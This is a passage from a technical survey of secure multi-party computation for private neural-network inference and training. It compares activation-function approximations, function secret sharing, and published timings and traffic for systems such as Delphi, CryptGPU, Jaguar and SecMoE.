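A table for 64-bit numbers would have 2^64 rows, so practical schemes use a binary tree of pseudorandom numbers. Each server starts from its own random seed and follows the bits of the public number down the tree. The keys contain a correction for each level, which brings the servers to the same state as soon as they leave the path of the secret threshold, and from then on their outputs cancel out. The keys grow with the number of bits, not the size of the table. For comparisons, *ARIANN* (2020) uses the fact that any other path leaves the threshold's path only once, either to the left (smaller) or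 to the right (larger). The servers add up one label per level, of which at most one is 1, and get the answer in a single pass down the tree. This made the keys much smaller than in an earlier scheme.

The comparison takes one opening. Pentyala and colleagues' complete ReLU takes three rounds, and the last round multiplies the sign bit by x.

Like a Beaver triple, each key can be used only once. For a large network, the keys take up gigabytes per prediction. Most systems assume that a trusted dealer makes the keys and so knows every mask. A dealer who colluded with either server could subtract the mask r from each opened value and read the network's intermediate results. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, note that two servers can make the keys without a dealer, but need a round of messages for every level of the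 tree.

Xue and colleagues instead put the dealer in a protected hardware module at each server, so that nobody has to send or store the keys. They acknowledge that function secret sharing then adds no formal confidentiality, because a module that has both r and x + r could compute the activation itself. In their cost model, doing so was marginally faster. They keep the technique so that existing programs still run and to support private database lookups.

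### Replacing the logistic function

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−u), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It requires an exponential and a division, both of which are expensive on shares. Polynomials are easier because they contain only sums and products. Mohassel and Zhang compared several of them with a substitute made of three straight pieces: 0 below −1/2, u + 1/2 from −1/2 to 1/2, and 1 above that. They tested logistic regression on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and on Arcene, a small cancer dataset, and found these accuracies:

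| Function used in training | MNIST | Arcene |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 98.64% | 86% |
| Three-piece substitute | 98.62% | 86% |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 42.17% | 72% |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 84.64% | 82% |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 98.54% | 86% |

They trained on plaintext, so the differences come from the functions alone.

The low-degree polynomials do badly because of their tails. The logistic function levels off at 0 and 1, whereas every polynomial eventually grows without limit. A standard degree-3 approximation, 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48, gives 0.729 at u = 1, close to the true 0.731, but −17.8 at u = 10, where the true value is almost exactly 1. During training, an error of that size produces a huge correction to the weights. The three-piece function is less accurate near zero, but it levels off at 0 and 1 as the logistic function does.

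The substitute takes two comparisons per number. Mohassel and Zhang got their best result by using it for predictions while keeping the update formula of the true logistic function. When they used the substitute's own derivative in the update, accuracy on MNIST fell to 97.96%.

A network that is already trained is more sensitive to approximation errors. Liu and colleagues took a language model trained with the exact logistic function and approximated the function only for prediction. They used a spline, a chain of short straight pieces that follow the curve, between −30 and 30, with 0 below that range and 1 above it. With more than 12 pieces, the loss was 4.76, compared with 4.74 for the original. This corresponds to about 2% higher perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty. With SecureML's three pieces, the loss diverged to infinity.

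SecureML's substitute is four times as steep as the logistic function at zero and already reaches 1 at u = 1/2, where the logistic function is 0.62. A model trained with the substitute can adjust its weights to this difference, but a model already trained with the logistic function would need retraining. The spline avoids retraining but requires roughly a dozen comparisons per number instead of two.

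### Quadratics in place of ReLU

Squaring a hidden number takes one multiplication and no comparison, so a quadratic is an attractive replacement for ReLU. Mohassel and Zhang tested this on a small MNIST network. They first replaced softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities, with a formula that divides each score's ReLU by the sum of all the ReLUs. With this change the network reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training with softmax. Using squares in the hidden layers as well lowered accuracy only to 93.1%. Liu and colleagues later raised the square network's accuracy to 97.6% with a better optimizer and batch normalization, so most of its errors came from the training method rather than the squares.

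Mishra and colleagues measured the saving per activation in Delphi in 2020:

| Activation | Online time | Online traffic | Preprocessing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (garbled circuit) | 85.3 microseconds | 2.048 kB | 17.5 kB |
| Quadratic | 0.03 microseconds | 0.008 kB | 0.152 kB |

For a network with 300,000 ReLUs, this adds up to about 5.9 gigabytes of traffic per prediction, of which 0.6 gigabytes is online, and about 26 seconds of online time. If every activation were quadratic, the totals would be 48 megabytes and 9 milliseconds.

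Deeper networks are hard to train with quadratic activations. Squaring 3 three times in a row gives 6,561. The derivative of x² is 2x, which has no upper limit, so the gradients can also grow at every layer until training diverges. ReLU's derivative is always 0 or 1. Mishra and colleagues therefore started from a trained ReLU network and gradually replaced selected ReLUs with quadratics. They used a weighted average of the two functions and shifted the weight towards the quadratic during training.

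Delphi's planner selects which ReLU layers to replace with quadratics. The model's owner sets the lowest acceptable accuracy, and the planner trains and scores different mixtures, searching for the one with the most quadratics that still meets the limit. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, networks could keep most of their accuracy with some quadratic layers, but replacing more layers lowered it further. The remaining ReLUs still need garbled circuits, so replacing half of the 300,000 would reduce the traffic only to about 2.9 gigabytes.

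### Binarized networks

*XONN* (2019) makes the whole network suitable for a garbled circuit by restricting weights and activations to +1 and −1, which a single bit can represent. The product of two such numbers is +1 if their bits match and −1 if they differ. An XNOR gate tests whether they match, and modern garbling schemes evaluate XNOR gates without sending any data. To compute a dot product, the circuit counts the matches. For (1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 1), two positions match and two differ, so the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0. The activation function then only has to test the sign of the dot product.

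XONN uses the same number of rounds however many layers the network has, which helps when the parties are far apart. In the 2019 tests, its latency was a seventh of Gazelle's. XONN can also use standard methods to protect garbled circuits against malicious parties. However, the owner has to train the network in binary form, so XONN cannot run an existing model unchanged.

### GELU and softmax in transformers

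Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. They also apply softmax in every attention layer. A classifier can omit the final softmax during prediction because softmax doesn't change which class has the highest score. But an attention layer uses the softmax values in its output, so the parties have to compute them.

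GELU(x) is almost 0 when x is very negative and almost x when x is large, so recent protocols use polynomials to approximate it only over short intervals between these extremes. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, uses four pieces with degrees up to 6. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 0 below −5, x above 3, and four quadratics in between. Its largest error is 0.012 and its average error is 0.0017. At x = 1, the approximation gives 0.853, while the true value is 0.841.

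SecMoE also reorders the computation so that the parties evaluate one quadratic instead of every piece. They first use five comparisons to find the interval containing the input, then secretly select that interval's coefficients and evaluate the quadratic. In a small model with 128 expert subnetworks, this cut the traffic for GELU by 44% and the time on a fast local network by 11% compared with BumbleBee.

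For softmax, the parties first find the largest score in each row through repeated comparisons, as in max pooling, and subtract it from every score in the row. Every exponent is then zero or negative. SecMoE follows BumbleBee in approximating e^x as (1 + x/64)^64, which takes six squarings. For x = −1, the approximation gives 0.365 instead of 0.368. For x below −13, the protocol outputs 0, which loses nothing because e^−13 is smaller than the smallest step that 18 fractional bits can represent. Finally, the parties divide each exponential by the sum of the exponentials in its row.

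Even these smooth functions depend heavily on sign tests. Totonchi Asl and colleagues found that comparisons made up 56% to 67% of the overhead of GELU and softmax in BumbleBee, and multiplications 29% to 37%. Function secret sharing can also select the interval. In the systems Xue and colleagues describe, it selects the spline piece for GELU or the exponential, and it can evaluate small functions by table lookup.

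The approximations appear to reduce accuracy very little. Shen and colleagues compared SecMoE with plaintext floating-point computation on three language tests. On CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, both scored 41.0 on a correlation scale that runs up to 100. On QNLI, which involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, SecMoE's accuracy was 90.2%, against 90.3% in plaintext. On RTE, which involves judging whether one text follows from another, it was 70.0%, against 69.9%. The tests have only 1,043, 1,000 and 277 examples, respectively, so a modest loss could go undetected. On RTE, a single answer changes accuracy by 0.36 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two averages.

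## Measured time and traffic for inference and training

The time for one activation or matrix product is a poor guide to how long a whole network takes, because each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. Researchers therefore time complete predictions, usually for a single image.

The table below lists such timings for convolutional networks. The two CIFAR-10 rows come from Juvekar and colleagues, who developed Gazelle, and the two ResNet-32 rows from Mishra and colleagues, who estimated Gazelle's time themselves. *CryptGPU* (2021) introduced a three-server system that runs entirely on graphics processors (GPUs), reran FALCON and quoted CrypTFlow's published figures. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) timed a new two-party system and reran two older ones, Cheetah and Rhombus. The last two rows come from *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and from Li and colleagues.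 Images are 32 by 32 pixels in the CIFAR sets, 64 by 64 in Tiny ImageNet and 224 by 224 in ImageNet.

| System | Network and dataset | Parties and security | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN (2017) | MiniONN's network, CIFAR-10 | 2, semi-honest | 72 s (online only) | 6.2 GB (online only) |
| Gazelle (2018) | MiniONN's network, CIFAR-10 | 2, semi-honest | 3.6 s (online only) | 0.3 GB (online only) |
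| Gazelle (2018) | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 2, semi-honest | about 82 s (online only, estimate) | – |
| Delphi (2020) | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 2, semi-honest | 3.8 s (online only) | 0.06 GB (online only) |
| FALCON (2020) | VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 3, semi-honest | 8.6 s | 0.16 GB |
| CryptGPU (2021) | VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 3, semi-honest | 2.3 s | 0.22 GB |
| CrypTFlow (2019) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3, semi-honest | 25.9 s | 6.9 GB |
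| CryptGPU (2021) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3, semi-honest | 9.3 s | 3.1 GB |
| Cheetah (2022, rerun 2026) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2, semi-honest | 121 s | 1.4 GB |
| Rhombus (rerun 2026) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2, semi-honest | 97 s | 0.8 GB |
| Jaguar (2026) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2, semi-honest | 32 s | 1.0 GB |
| OptiPrime (2026) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2, semi-honest | 14.6 s | – |
| TAMI-MPC (2026) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2, semi-honest, trusted hardware | 108 s (mobile network) | – |

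### Why the rows do not form a ranking

Seven rows give times for ResNet-50, but on very different hardware. Jeong and colleagues gave each system four processor threads and turned off vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. With those instructions on, Jaguar took 25.6 seconds instead of 32.4. Yu and colleagues used 16 threads and, in some tests, a programmable chip that speeds up the server's homomorphic encryption. They don't say which hardware or network the 14.6 seconds refers to. TAMI-MPC's 108 seconds is for devices comparable to sensors and wearables.

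Network speed matters as much. Jaguar's time rose from 32 to 52 seconds when Jeong and colleagues replaced the simulated local network (384 MB/s) with a long-distance link (62.5 MB/s and a 20-millisecond round trip). CryptGPU's three servers were in one data-centre region, with links of 1.25 GB/s. At Jaguar's long-distance speed, each server would need about 16 seconds just to send its third of the 3.1 GB. The three-server systems also require that no two servers collude.

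Some systems also changed the network. CryptGPU replaced max pooling with average pooling, which is less demanding. Delphi's figure of 60 MB of online traffic for ResNet-32 must reflect a much larger change, the replacement of most ReLUs with quadratic functions, because the network would need about 600 MB with ReLU throughout.

Leaving out preprocessing can also make a system look faster. In the iDASH competition, Pentyala and colleagues averaged under 10 milliseconds per prediction, counting only online time, and their results matched the plaintext model to within 0.02%. The servers also processed large batches, the model's weights were public, and the team had designed the model for MPC, making it less than a quarter the size of the competition's reference model.

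### Where the time goes

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers because the machines and networks are the same. When Jeong and colleagues profiled Cheetah on ResNet-50, convolutions took 97 of the 121 seconds. Number-theoretic transforms, which Cheetah uses to multiply encrypted polynomials, accounted for 68% of the convolution time.

Jaguar removes these transforms from the server's work by using a power of two, instead of the usual primes, as the ciphertext modulus. The server multiplies whole ciphertexts by single filter weights, shifts them and adds them up. It reduces numbers modulo a power of two simply by discarding the top bits. This modulus also lets the server truncate encrypted results without communication, so truncation can come before ReLU instead of after it. ReLU then works on shorter numbers, and the time for ReLU and truncation together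 fell from 18.8 to 8.1 seconds.

For a layer with 512 channels of 4 by 4 pixels, Cheetah's convolution method was more than three times as fast as Jaguar's, although such layers account for little of the total time. Jaguar also sends about 28% more data on ResNet-50 than Rhombus, which is designed for the 1-by-1 convolutions that produce most of that network's traffic.

Once special hardware speeds up the encryption, the network connection becomes the main delay. Yu and colleagues added an accelerator chip to Cheetah, but a ResNet-50 prediction became only 1.37 times faster. Most of the numbers in Cheetah's reply ciphertexts are filler. OptiPrime removes the filler and packs the useful results together, cutting traffic to 11–59% of Cheetah's. Whole predictions became up to 5.7 times faster on ordinary processors and up to 4.2 times faster with the accelerator.

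Shorter numbers also save time but can reduce accuracy. With 12 to 14 fractional bits, ResNet-50's output scores in *CryptGPU* were off by almost 5% on average. The final choice of 20 bits brought the error below 0.02% but required 64-bit shares. Coarser numbers can still work, because an error in the scores matters only if it changes which class ranks first. OptiPrime stores weights and activations in 8 bits and computes modulo 2^21. With this setup, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, compared with 76.1% in floating point. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, fell more, from 71.9% to 69.7%.

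### Overhead relative to plaintext

*CryptGPU* reports that a ResNet-50 prediction took 9.31 seconds under MPC and 0.011 seconds in plaintext on a GPU, a ratio of about 850. The paper summarizes the gap as 1,000 times, but the ratio ranges from about 540 for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, to 3,900 for VGG16 on ImageNet.

GPUs help most when there is enough work to use their full capacity. On a single CIFAR-10 image, FALCON ran AlexNet on CPUs in 0.11 seconds, while CryptGPU took 0.91 seconds on GPUs. But CryptGPU processed a batch of 64 images in 1.09 seconds, or 0.017 seconds each. Batching helped much less for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where a batch of eight cut the time per image from 9.3 to 5.4 seconds. Traffic grows in proportion to batch size, so batching does not reduce the traffic per image.

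Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, measured the overhead without network traffic. They ran several small neural networks on a laptop in CrypTen, an MPC framework for the PyTorch machine-learning library. With a single party, predictions took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as in plaintext. The single-party setup isolates the time added by fixed-point arithmetic and MPC versions of the activation functions, but it provides no privacy because one party holds all the data.

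With two parties on the same laptop, a small convolutional network took 466 milliseconds, roughly 900 times the 0.5 milliseconds it took in plaintext. With five parties it took 3.3 seconds, about 6,500 times the plaintext time. These ratios are rough because the plaintext time varied by 0.2 milliseconds between runs. Communication over a real network would add more delay.

Protocols designed for many parties can limit this growth. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) packs several values into each share. It compares this system with the 2024 protocol by Liu, Xie and Yu, which ran out of memory on VGG16 in the 2026 paper's setup. Packing cut total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8, but total running time by a factor of at most 1.8.

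### Training

Training takes far more time and traffic than inference because it runs thousands of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. In 2017, Mohassel and Zhang used SecureML to train a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST for 15 epochs. With ReLU, the online phase took 4,240 seconds (71 minutes) on a local network, and preprocessing took about 290,000 seconds (3.4 days). Accuracy was about one percentage point below that of ordinary training.

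Mohassel and Zhang reported that a single training step over a long-distance link took 30.52 seconds online and about 2,200 seconds in preprocessing. Fifteen epochs in batches of 128 take about 7,000 steps, so at that rate the full run would have taken about 2.5 days online and 178 days in preprocessing.

Three-server systems made convolutional networks feasible. Wagh and colleagues reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST with SecureNN in 2019. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2022), Marcel Keller and Ke Sun trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST in 3.5 hours. They described it as the first MNIST classifier trained purely under MPC to come within 0.2% of the accuracy of plaintext training. They also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and the training converged within a few hours.

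Published training times for larger networks may be extrapolated from short runs. FALCON can train AlexNet and VGG16, and the CryptGPU paper compares the two systems on one AlexNet training step on 128 Tiny ImageNet images. The step took 416 seconds with FALCON and 11.3 seconds with CryptGPU. The paper extrapolates that 100 epochs would take about 375 days with FALCON and 10 days with CryptGPU. The same calculation using its plaintext timing gives about 13 minutes. FALCON's actual time would be somewhat longer because its code could not compute the output layer's gradients.

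Almost all of CryptGPU's advantage over FALCON came from the linear layers, which took 5.6 seconds instead of 402. FALCON was faster on ReLU, at 1.9 seconds against 4.2. GPU memory limited CryptGPU to eight Tiny ImageNet images at a time when training VGG16. CryptGPU did not train any ResNets because it lacked batch normalization for training.

The developers estimate that private training is roughly 2,000 times slower than plaintext training overall. Their AlexNet timings give lower ratios, about 600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,100 on Tiny ImageNet.

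CryptGPU's accuracy tests were real training runs, but short ones:

| Network and dataset | Epochs | CryptGPU | Plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 5 | 93.97% | 93.34% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 59.60% | 59.77% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 17.82% | 17.51% |

Both AlexNet runs started from weights already trained in the ordinary way. The results suggest that MPC does not disturb training over a few thousand steps, but they do not show whether a large network would converge from random weights.

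Later GPU systems include Piranha. *Wildest Dreams* (2024), a survey of private training, describes it as a common GPU layer for two-, three- and four-server protocols, including SecureML's and FALCON's. Zhou and colleagues found that Piranha's code left out a random mask, which is a good reason to measure accuracy with the full protocol running.

Training time depended heavily on bandwidth in a recent medical application. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports training a model for 20 epochs on three servers in about 1,200 seconds at 5 gigabits per second and about 2,700 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. If total time is computation plus transfer, transfer took roughly 1,900 of the 2,700 seconds. PriCell, an earlier system in which the data owners do the computing, took about 1,550 seconds with ten parties at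 1 gigabit per second.

The researchers checked accuracy on a different task, estimating the share of leukaemia cells in a sample. The average error on 42 test inputs was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in plaintext.

### Language models

Researchers usually report a language model's time and traffic per generated token (a word or part of one) or per pass over a text. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the three-server system PUMA was the first to run a model with 7 billion parameters, taking about five minutes per token. Most evaluations still use models no larger than about the size of BERT, which has 110 million parameters in its base version.

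Function secret sharing on GPUs is much faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran LLaMA-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters, on two servers with one GPU each. A pass over 64 tokens, enough to predict the next one, took 8.9 seconds online. BERT-Base took 1.15 seconds for 128 tokens and sent 0.89 GB. Ma and colleagues calculated that the BERT-Base run would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower link with a 4-millisecond delay.

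Ma and colleagues work in an easier setting than many two-party systems do, since the weights are public and a dealer prepares the keys. They also tried BumbleBee and BOLT, which hide the weights from the client and need no dealer. On ordinary processors, BERT took about 290 seconds with BumbleBee and 295 to 354 seconds with BOLT, depending on which party they timed. BOLT sent 58 GB. They caution that the results aren't directly comparable because the hardware differed.

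Running time also depends on how a model is enlarged. SecMoE, by Shen and colleagues, uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the model's subnetworks process each token. The server must not see which expert a token goes to, because the choice reveals something about the text. Running every expert and hiding which result is used would protect the choice, but would lose the computation saved by the design. In SecMoE, the parties instead select one expert's weights under encryption and run only that expert. With this method, a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long to run.

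Online times for function secret sharing leave out the time spent making and sending the one-time keys. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the keys and other one-time material came to 13.7 GB for BERT-Base and 134 GB for LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens. At 1 GB/s, the speed they give for a local network, sending the LLaMA-7B material would take over two minutes, about 15 times as long as the online computation.

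Without protected hardware to make the keys, each query uses up 17.1 GB of one-time material for BERT-Base with 128 tokens and 256 GB for LLaMA2-7B, according to earlier work cited by Xue and colleagues. In that work, making the keys inside protected hardware at each server cut BERT-Base's time on a local network from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds. Xue and colleagues report that security against malicious servers raises the BERT-Base figure to 37.6 GB if a dealer sends the keys. Their hardware design would cut this to under 1 MB and answer in about 3.8 seconds, according to a performance model rather than a timed run.
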